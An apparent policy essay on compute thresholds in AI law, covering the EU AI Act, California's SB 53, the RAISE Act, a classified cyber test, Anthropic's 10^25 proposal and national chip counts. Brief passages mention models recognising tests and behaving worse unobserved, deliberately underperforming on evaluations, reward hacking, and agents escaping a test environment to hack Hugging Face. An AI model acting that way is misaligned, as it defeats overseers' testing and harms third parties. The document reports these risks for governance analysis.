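Anthropic has since published scores from its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, in which lower is better. According to IT之家, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Scores improved as the pretrained models got larger. Kaplan warns that the models have also become better at recognising tests, so they may behave worse when nobody is testing them. Even if accurate, the scores measure only how the models tend to behave. A well-behaved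 model that can find software flaws is still dangerous if someone steals and retrains it.

Risk also depends on people and institutions outside the company. The same hacking ability does less harm if defenders use it first to repair their software, and more if many criminals obtain it. Heim and Koessler therefore doubt that regulators should hold a threshold at a constant level of capability, even if they could measure capability.

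Small specialised models are a clearer exception. The 2023 American order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, one-thousandth of its general threshold. By July 2024, analysts estimated that one model had reached the lower threshold. A model can help design proteins, possibly including dangerous ones, without being able to write an essay or a computer program, so it needs much less training.

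A low threshold does not solve the problem. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. The evidence that these tools improve predictably with compute is thin. At the prices Heim and Koessler use, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could pay. A regulator using that threshold would have to oversee many developers, with little reason to think that tools above it were more dangerous than tools below it. Heim and Koessler are undecided about whether compute thresholds make sense for biology. They see a somewhat better case for applying them to language models trained on biological data, though the evidence there is also scarce.

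### Inference in place of training

A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by using more compute each time it runs, and this compute does not count towards a training threshold. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts and have a program choose the best. Pachocki notes that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss.

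Ansari lists four ways, identified earlier by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a highly capable model below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or spend an unusually large amount of compute on inference. Only the last needs no extra training. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise require 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the developer made up the difference with repeated attempts or longer reasoning. The hundredfold reduction is only illustrative. The actual tradeoff between training and inference compute can't be measured from the scores for o1 and o3, because those models had both more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning than GPT-4o.

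A hypothetical case shows when such an exchange would be worthwhile. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, 10^26 operations will train a model with about 900 billion parameters, and 10^24 will train one with about 90 billion. Suppose the large model solves a task in one attempt of 10,000 tokens, and the small one needs 100 attempts of the same length. At two operations per parameter per token, the large model uses 1.8 × 10^16 operations per task and the small one uses 1.8 × 10^17.

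| Tasks | Large model, training and use (FLOP) | Small model, training and use (FLOP) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 600 million | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 10 billion | 2.8 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 |

The small model costs far less than the larger one for a million tasks but far more for ten billion. A company with hundreds of millions of customers therefore has a good reason to train the larger model, which a threshold would cover. A criminal group planning a few attacks doesn't have that reason, and neither does a laboratory that uses a model only for its own research, though these are some of the uses that worry regulators most.

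Repeated attempts have limits too. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If the chance on each attempt is one in 10,000, the result is only about 1%. Somebody also has to recognise the correct answer. A program can check whether code runs or a proof is valid, but there is no quick check for a business plan or the design of a new pathogen. Inference can therefore replace a good deal of training in programming and mathematics, but probably less elsewhere.

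### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Until late 2026, the debate about thresholds relied heavily on outsiders' estimates of training compute. On 4 December, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

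McCandlish concluded that compute is a weaker guide to progress at the frontier than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. As AI does more of the research on algorithms, capabilities could improve faster even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish still considers compute essential to AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected models beyond the existing frontier to take between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, and considered them the most important to cover because their dangers would be hardest to predict. Some of Anthropic's models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26, which is strong evidence against a threshold at that level. Their lower compute also fits the usual assumption that efficiency triples every year. At that rate, performance that took 10^26 operations in mid-2024 would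 have taken about 7 × 10^24 by December 2026.

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counted the compute. 机器之心 describes the figure as the compute for a single training run, which might leave out reinforcement learning or synthetic data. Whether a model exceeds 10^26 can depend on whether those stages are counted. "Most" also doesn't specify how many of the year's models were above the threshold, or which ones.

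Anthropic described 10^26 operations as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to bring more Claude models under the rules, so some of them were presumably trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. McCandlish also said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic cannot confirm this without seeing their figures. Still, it is recommending a rule that would likely cover more of its own models, so it is not arguing from the usual self-interest.

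One of McCandlish's examples is weaker. McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left outside the rules an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That may not have been the compute threshold. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) explains that the law also sets a high threshold for the harm that makes an incident reportable, such as deaths. If California meant the harm threshold, OpenAI would not have had to report the attack however much compute the model had used.

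### Two kinds of error

A threshold can fail by missing dangerous models or by covering harmless ones. Lowering it reduces the first error and increases the second. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 10 are dangerous. The numbers below are invented:

| Threshold | Models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 40 | 2 | 32 |
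| Original, after gains in efficiency | 40 | 6 | 36 |
| Lowered tenfold | 200 | 2 | 192 |

With the original threshold, a regulator who examines 4% of the models will find 80% of the dangerous ones. Efficiency gains then move four dangerous models below the threshold, while larger but harmless models take their places above it. Lowering the threshold brings the four back, but the regulator must then examine five times as many models. Heim and Koessler describe the same dilemma. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a dangerous model needs less compute, but also a reason to raise it, because more small companies and academic groups can reach any given level.

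Most of the evidence against compute thresholds concerns capable models that fall below them. Such models can stay below a threshold through specialisation in biology, distillation, heavy use of inference or efficient training like Anthropic's. This evidence does not show how many of the models below a threshold are dangerous. The California incident cannot settle that either, because nobody has published a compute figure for the model involved.

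There is less evidence about harmless models. A large training run can produce a less capable model than a smaller run with more reinforcement learning, as GPT-4.5 shows, but a less capable model is not necessarily harmless. The number of models above a fixed threshold is also growing. In July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. The first in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would follow within a few years. It warned that such projections increasingly undercount as a threshold falls behind the frontier, because models well below the frontier get less attention and documentation. However, if Anthropic's competitors are also more efficient than outsiders think, the estimates could be too high.

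The premise that a threshold covers only a few developers was therefore true in 2024 and 2025, but whether it holds depends on the date. The premise that compute can be measured early has held up better, because a developer still has to plan a large pretraining run in advance. However, reinforcement learning can continue after release, and nobody knows at the start how much inference customers will buy.

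### Compared with what?

Defenders of thresholds reply that without an initial filter, officials would have to assess every new model from scratch, even though most are plainly harmless. Other regulators use crude filters too. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the ecological risk only if it does. The EU places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although smaller platforms can also do harm.

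Testing capabilities directly would be more accurate but has other problems. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's result, and testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability. A company can choose tests that suit it or train its model to do badly when tested, and a model might underperform deliberately. Somebody must also decide which of the thousands of new models to test.

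Another option is to correct compute for progress in algorithms. "Effective compute" is the amount of compute that a model would have needed with the methods of a reference year. If a developer uses 3 × 10^25 operations with methods four times as efficient, its effective compute is 1.2 × 10^26 operations. This would address the main weakness of a fixed threshold, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure efficiency, and a company would have to reveal how efficient its methods are. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that companies use effective compute internally but that regulators not use it.

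Pachocki proposes limits based on loss together with other measurements. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so a developer could not stay within a limit by training more efficiently. But a limit on loss alone would have applied to GPT-4.5 before o3, just as a limit on pretraining compute might have. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed tasks can teach a model to maximise its score by any means.

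The defence works well against the objection that thresholds cover harmless models, because further scrutiny can correct that mistake. Under the AI Act, a provider above the threshold can show that its model does not pose systemic risk, which takes some paperwork and testing. The defence is weaker for risky models that the threshold misses, because a regulator who relies only on the threshold will never test them. A first filter should therefore err on the low side, provided that the duties it triggers are light. Heim and Koessler likewise want crude measures to lead only to light and reversible requirements.

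Anthropic's proposal keeps a compute threshold but lowers it tenfold, and McCandlish also wants regulators to look at capabilities and the speed of AI research. If efficiency continues to triple every year, a tenfold cut offsets about 2.1 years of progress. After that, the regulator will have to lower the threshold again or accept that more capable models fall below it.

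## How compute thresholds in law are set, revised and dropped

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations are close to the compute used to train the largest models of 2023, and neither came from a measurement of danger. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest that year, took an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, according to Kumar and Manning, and outsiders put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25. The 10^26 threshold was twice the largest known training run, so it covered no known model yet, while 10^25 covered those two models and perhaps a few more.

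The US and EU thresholds had different purposes. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was aimed at the next generation of models. Companies planning to train one had to report to the government on the training, their protections against theft of the model and its safety test results. The order gave no reason for choosing 10^26. The European Union's negotiators wanted extra duties for the most advanced models already in use, and settled on 10^25 that December. The European Commission explained that the capabilities of models above the threshold were not yet well enough understood. This is a good reason to watch the largest models, but it would have supported 5 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25 equally well.

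The American order also set its reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

### From Washington to the states

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. He did so because he opposed regulating AI developers in this way, not because he wanted a different threshold. In a later executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), he takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that his predecessor had placed on them. When he rescinded the order, no released model was known to have crossed its 10^26 threshold. Grok-3, the first to do so in Epoch AI's data, came out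 a month later.

California's legislature had already passed a bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and answer in court for some kinds of serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

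Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It has no separate rule for small specialised models, so his objection to SB 1047's threshold applies equally to SB 53. But SB 53 has lighter duties, mainly requiring developers to publish information and report serious incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a full safety framework. A crude threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light, which makes the two decisions easier to reconcile.

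New York's RAISE Act originally had a broader definition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which would have closed one of the gaps in a rule based on training compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two laws with an Illinois bill, SB 315, and a draft federal law called the Great American AI Act. It finds that all four define a frontier model in much the same way, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

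| Rule | Threshold | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 operations | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Newsom vetoed it |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | 10^26 operations, for exports of model weights | The Trump administration declined to enforce it |
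| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Close to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | A classified test of cyber capability | In force, but voluntary for developers |

Congress has not passed a federal AI law, but bills in both chambers use a threshold of 10^26 operations. A 2025 Senate bill would require developers to submit models above that threshold to a Department of Energy testing programme, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The House bill in Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold to define a frontier model.

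When states copy an existing threshold, companies already know the number, and a company that operates in several states can prepare for a single definition. But the drafters of 2026 have copied a threshold of 10^26 operations, which was twice the compute used in the largest training run of 2023, and better algorithms have since changed what that much compute can produce.

Of the American thresholds in the table, one was dropped after a change of president, another was vetoed, and a third was dropped because a new administration disliked the rule it was part of. None was dropped because somebody showed that the number was wrong. The state thresholds could also be dropped for political reasons, since some of the federal proposals would override state laws.

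### The European presumption

The AI Act presumes that a model above the European threshold has "high-impact capabilities", but the provider can contest its classification as a model with systemic risk. When it notifies the Commission that the model has crossed the threshold, the provider may argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

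The obvious candidate for an exception is a mediocre model produced by a large training run. Putting the burden of proof on the provider makes sense because it has the test results. But to escape the duties, the provider has to persuade the Commission that its model is well behind the leading ones while also persuading customers to buy it, which is awkward.

Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, such as one trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, among other things. A model that reaches 10,000 registered business users in the Union is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

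This addresses the complaint that a compute threshold misses efficient models, but only if the Commission learns of them, and no one has to notify it about models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by three months. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, which the legislature would have to pass.

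The Commission does not appear to have used this power by December 2026. One difficulty is that the Act allows the threshold to go up or down, as Kumar and Manning note. Providers of unremarkable models would like it to rise as training runs grow, while people worried about efficient models would like it to fall, so leaving it unchanged draws less objection than moving it either way.

### A secret test in place of a public number

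In June 2026 the United States again set out to identify dangerous AI models, this time without a compute threshold. Executive Order 14409 selects models through a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order aims both to accelerate AI innovation and to improve security.

Section 3 of the order gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects government systems, makes the designation after consulting other officials. The order contains no compute figure.

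Designation places no duty on the developer. Under the order's voluntary framework, a company can ask whether a model in development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) says Trump had postponed a broader version in May, reportedly after technology executives objected.

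Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, but in the same month the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The order gives the government no power to do this, so it must have relied on some other authority.

A good test should identify models that can break into computers better than a count of operations does. It can detect a model that is strong because of efficient training, distillation or reinforcement learning, none of which a compute threshold captures well. Keeping the test secret also helps, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, and testers can include software flaws that would be dangerous to publish.

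But a test needs counting rules, just as a fleet does. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and the threshold is 60. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on tasks of this kind would usually score between 50 and 70, so chance could decide whether it reaches the threshold. With 400 tasks, the usual range narrows to 55–65%. The number of attempts allowed per task matters even more. A model that solves a task on one try in five will solve it at least once in ten independent tries 89% of the time. Testers who allow different numbers of attempts could therefore place the same model far below or far above the threshold, even if they all apply their own rules correctly.

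With a public threshold of 10^26, a developer can work out before training whether the law will apply, and a journalist or competitor can at least estimate this. But outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA applies the same benchmark to every company or has quietly changed it. The benchmark also covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside the definition.

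These drawbacks are tolerable in a voluntary scheme. They would be much harder to accept if Congress attached penalties to the designation, because a company could then break a rule it was not allowed to read. A partial remedy could follow Churchill's 1938 proposal for an independent inquiry that could examine secret air strength in private. Auditors with security clearances could check whether the NSA treats companies alike and report their conclusion without revealing the questions.

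### The dispute over 10^25

The argument over public numbers continued in Congress. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules for developers that meet both of these conditions:

- they develop models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP;
- they earn more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

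Such developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and engage independent evaluators. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic added that dangerous models may need less compute over time, and that introducing a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

The company later turned these ideas into a draft bill and showed it privately to some congressional offices. Politico reported on the draft on 16 October. The next day David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote on X that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His post appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

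Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that compliance costs would help established companies because rich laboratories could absorb them more easily than small firms. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

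This is a strong objection to a threshold of 10^25 operations on its own. Heim and Koessler estimated that this much computing would cost about $7 million in 2024. If prices have kept falling at the rate they cited, it now costs about $3 million, which many start-ups could afford. The European Union already has such a threshold, with no exemption for small companies, so an American start-up that releases a large model there is subject to it whatever Congress does.

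The objection is much weaker against Anthropic's published framework. A start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations but has $40 million in revenue and a research budget of $150 million meets only the compute condition, so the rules would not apply to it. If compliance cost every company $5 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a company earning $50 million and 1% for one earning $500 million. This is the unfairness that Sacks describes, but the smaller company would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion on research.

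The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies the combined test would cover. Amazon and Microsoft may belong on the list too, since they also train large models and have the money, but the test would still cover far fewer than most Silicon Valley companies.

Two points support Sacks. First, he was attacking the draft bill, which may not include the framework's revenue and spending conditions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes them as part of the framework but doesn't confirm that they are in the bill. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, which suggests that it includes them, but the wording of an early draft could be looser. Second, Sacks wrote "eventually". The revenue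 threshold Anthropic proposed would rise only with inflation, and AI companies' revenues have been growing much faster than prices. More of them will pass $500 million each year unless the agency raises the threshold in its annual review.

His comparison with 10^27 is less convincing. Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations, so some frontier models were within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. Relative to those models, a threshold of 10^25 makes allowance for efficient training rather than capturing developers who have fallen behind.

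Anthropic does not seem to have answered Sacks directly, but Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, replied to critics of the draft in a post that Zvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino addressed four criticisms, on state laws, the power to block models, "risk thresholds" and the lessons of the summer's security incidents. The risk thresholds are based on expected harm, while compute helps determine who must test and report. According to CNA, the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model only if grave harm was foreseeable and imminent, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt.

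McCandlish came closer to a reply by saying that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than its competitors, and IT之家 reported that the company considered this reasonable. But this does not address the cost to small firms. The best answer to that is still the second condition in the framework.

Anthropic has moved towards Sacks's position on company size. In July 2025, its paper *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* gave annual revenue of around $100 million as an example of a cut-off. A year later, the company proposed $500 million, along with a compute threshold one-tenth of the one it had supported in California. The new proposal would therefore cover more models from fewer companies.

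OpenAI published its federal proposal eight days before Anthropic's framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposal for detailing how federal law would override state law while largely leaving policymakers to define thresholds and decide how to measure them. Anthropic's framework does include a number, which Sacks can dispute.

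### How many models will each threshold cover?

The number of companies burdened by the 10^25 threshold depends partly on how many models exceed it. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would be above each threshold by the end of 2028. They expected the total compute available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023, when training runs within a factor of ten of the year's largest used most of the compute.

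| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range | Implied growth per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^25 | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 | 1.6 times |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 | 2.7 times |

More new models were expected to exceed the fixed thresholds each year than the year before. But a threshold set one order of magnitude below the largest run to date would rise along with the models, so it would catch 14 to 16 new models a year on the median forecast, with a range of 6 to 35.

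The number of models regulators will have to supervise may differ from these figures. It could be lower because some of the models will be available only in China, and the European rules for general-purpose models may not cover image and video generators. Companies that modify a model heavily can become providers of a new one, which would add to the number, and Kumar and Manning did not count those. Their data came from Epoch AI's list of notable models, so the figure for 10^25 becomes more likely to be too low as time passes.

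If growth is steady, the median forecasts imply about 65 models above 10^25 and 11 above 10^26 by December 2026. There seems to be no later count on the same basis, and any such count would consist largely of outsiders' estimates.

The limited evidence suggests fewer models above 10^26 than forecast. If outsiders overestimate other companies' compute as they did Anthropic's, some models they place above the threshold are below it. For example, if an estimate of 2 × 10^26 is three times too high, the model used only about 7 × 10^25. The forecast also assumed that developers would keep spending on larger training runs as they had before 2024, but OpenAI cut its pretraining compute for GPT-5. The forecast for 10^25 is more likely to hold, because about 30 models had already passed that threshold by April 2025 and even efficient developers now train above it.

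### Other ways to choose

The main advantage of a relative threshold, set as a fraction of the largest training run in the world, is that it would keep the regulator's workload steady. But to apply it, a company has to know the size of that run, which its competitors keep secret. With a threshold of one tenth, a developer that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP would be above it if the record is 5 × 10^26 and below it if the record is 10^27. Outsiders' estimates of the record often differ by more than this factor of two. The regulator could collect the figures in confidence and announce the threshold each year, but it would have no figure for a secret run abroad.

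Under a relative threshold, old models eventually stop being covered. If the threshold is one tenth of the largest training run and the largest run grows fourfold a year, a record-setting model falls below the threshold after about 20 months, even though it has not become any safer. A law could avoid this by fixing a model's status at release, but the regulator would then have to supervise a growing number of old models, which the relative threshold was supposed to prevent.

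When a law sets its threshold in dollars, the equivalent number of operations rises automatically as chips improve. SB 1047's $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. If the price of computing halves every 2.1 years, the same sum would buy twice as many by late 2026 and four times as many, or about 5.7 × 10^26, by late 2028. The rising threshold spares small companies, but safety would call for a lower one, because more efficient developers need fewer operations to build a dangerous model.

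Revenue is easier to audit than compute because companies already report it to investors and tax authorities, but it is a poor sign of danger. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, points out that the revenue threshold in the Great American AI Act draft would have let a well-funded laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any obligations. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commentary says, every developer above 10^26 operations must file transparency and incident reports. A second level, at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, adds an annual independent audit. The third level, at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, requires continuing assessment by a licensed organisation and would apply to roughly five companies.

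"AI-derived revenue" needs its own counting rule. The figure is obvious for a company that sells access to a chatbot, but a search company that uses AI to choose advertisements could attribute almost all its revenue to AI or almost none. Research spending is just as open to interpretation, because a company has to decide whether to include its self-driving cars and the chips it rents to serve customers.

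Spending rules apply to companies rather than models. Unlike thresholds based on training operations, they can cover everything a large developer does, including the models it uses only internally, the compute it uses for inference, and the several smaller models it builds in place of one big one. But they don't cover dangerous models from small companies at all. Lawmakers also have to add up the spending of affiliated companies, or a developer could avoid the rules by splitting in two.

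Four hypothetical developers show how the rules differ:

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | AI revenue per year | AI research spending per year | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 3 × 10^25 | $40 million | $150 million | Yes | No | No |
| Laboratory with no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Only if it releases the model in the EU | Basic duties | Yes |
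| Large, efficient developer | 6 × 10^25 | $10 billion | $8 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Software company adapting an open model | 2 × 10^24 | $900 million | $300 million | No | No | No |

None of the four would be subject to SB 53's full duties. The laboratory has too little revenue and the large developer too little compute, though a regulator would probably most want to examine these two. Anthropic's two conditions would cover only them. The start-up would be exempt, which is reasonable if its model is ordinary but a mistake if it specialises in virology.

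Another proposal, a draft statute by Dean W. Ball, sets the threshold at 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year. It defines a user as a distinct person who has logged in, or sent a request through the developer's programming interface, at least once in the month. A user threshold suits harms that grow with a product's reach. It fits poorly with sabotage or weapons, where one user is enough, and it would not cover a model that only the developer's own staff can use. The count is also uncertain, because if a bank builds a customer service tool on the model, requests from a million customers may reach the developer through a single account.

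Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, and support for them has grown as compute has become a weaker guide. According to IT之家, Kaplan wants regulators to combine several measures, including benchmark scores after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors stationed at the companies to watch their work. A combination of measures is harder to game than a single score, but it requires rules for weighing a good result on one measure against a bad result on another, which is where the naval yardstick failed.

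The tests also need independent evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could take fees from the developers they examine, as long as payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient, and Cimino wrote that Anthropic was working on ways to stop developers from shopping for the most lenient one. Until there are enough independent evaluators, a compute threshold combined with a measure of company size is probably the most workable way to decide which developers must give them access.

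## Compute balance and compute limits between rival states

No government appears to have declared AI parity as its goal. The United States and China both say they want to lead. The White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. American Global Strategies (2026), a consulting firm, quotes the plan's claim that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The size of an ecosystem could be measured by its chips, models, users or revenue.

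China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes the goal as an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. China could reach both figures whatever the United States does, so they don't measure parity.

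The American chip rule of January 2026 comes closest to a parity pledge. Its stated aim is to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Like Baldwin's 1934 promise that Britain would not be inferior in the air, this aim did not specify a unit of measurement. Nor has anyone said how large a lead would be enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead was needed and getting no clear answer.

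It is unclear whether any armed force measures its AI strength in compute. The US Defense Department publishes its AI budget request, which rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Training compute would be an awkward measure for a military because the size of a training run doesn't show how many weapons, if any, use the resulting model. Most public comparisons of national compute come from research groups and former officials. One such official is Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council. In *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China, he says that what matters is total computing power, or the quality of a country's chips multiplied by their quantity.

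### Converting chips to a common unit

Analysts usually do this multiplication in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines the unit by a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A million of Nvidia's H20s count as only about 150,000, because the unit measures operations per second and leaves out the H20's fast memory.

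The formula also uses the manufacturer's rated speed without adjusting for real performance. McGuire says Huawei's Ascend 910C is only slightly worse than an H100 on paper but probably quite a bit worse in use. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power by rated speed, but warned that this might not be true of real performance.

A country's total compute also depends on whether chips are counted by owner, location or user. Epoch AI assigns each chip to the company that owns it, so chips in Indonesia that a Chinese company rents from Oracle count as Oracle's. They would count toward Indonesia's total by location and China's by use. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) counts by location and finds that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

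Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned more than two thirds of the total. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total, from its figures because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The error was large compared with China's total.

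Any count of computing capacity also goes out of date quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year, so a year-old count covers less than a third of current capacity.

### Smuggled and rented chips

China's total compute is the most uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all China's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, about a quarter of what China made itself or bought legally. That implies a legal supply of about 1.2 million and a total between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. Smuggled chips could be anywhere from a fifth to more than half of that total.

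An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, was just as wide, with smuggling supplying between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024. Trade records provide an independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though the gap doesn't confirm what was shipped.

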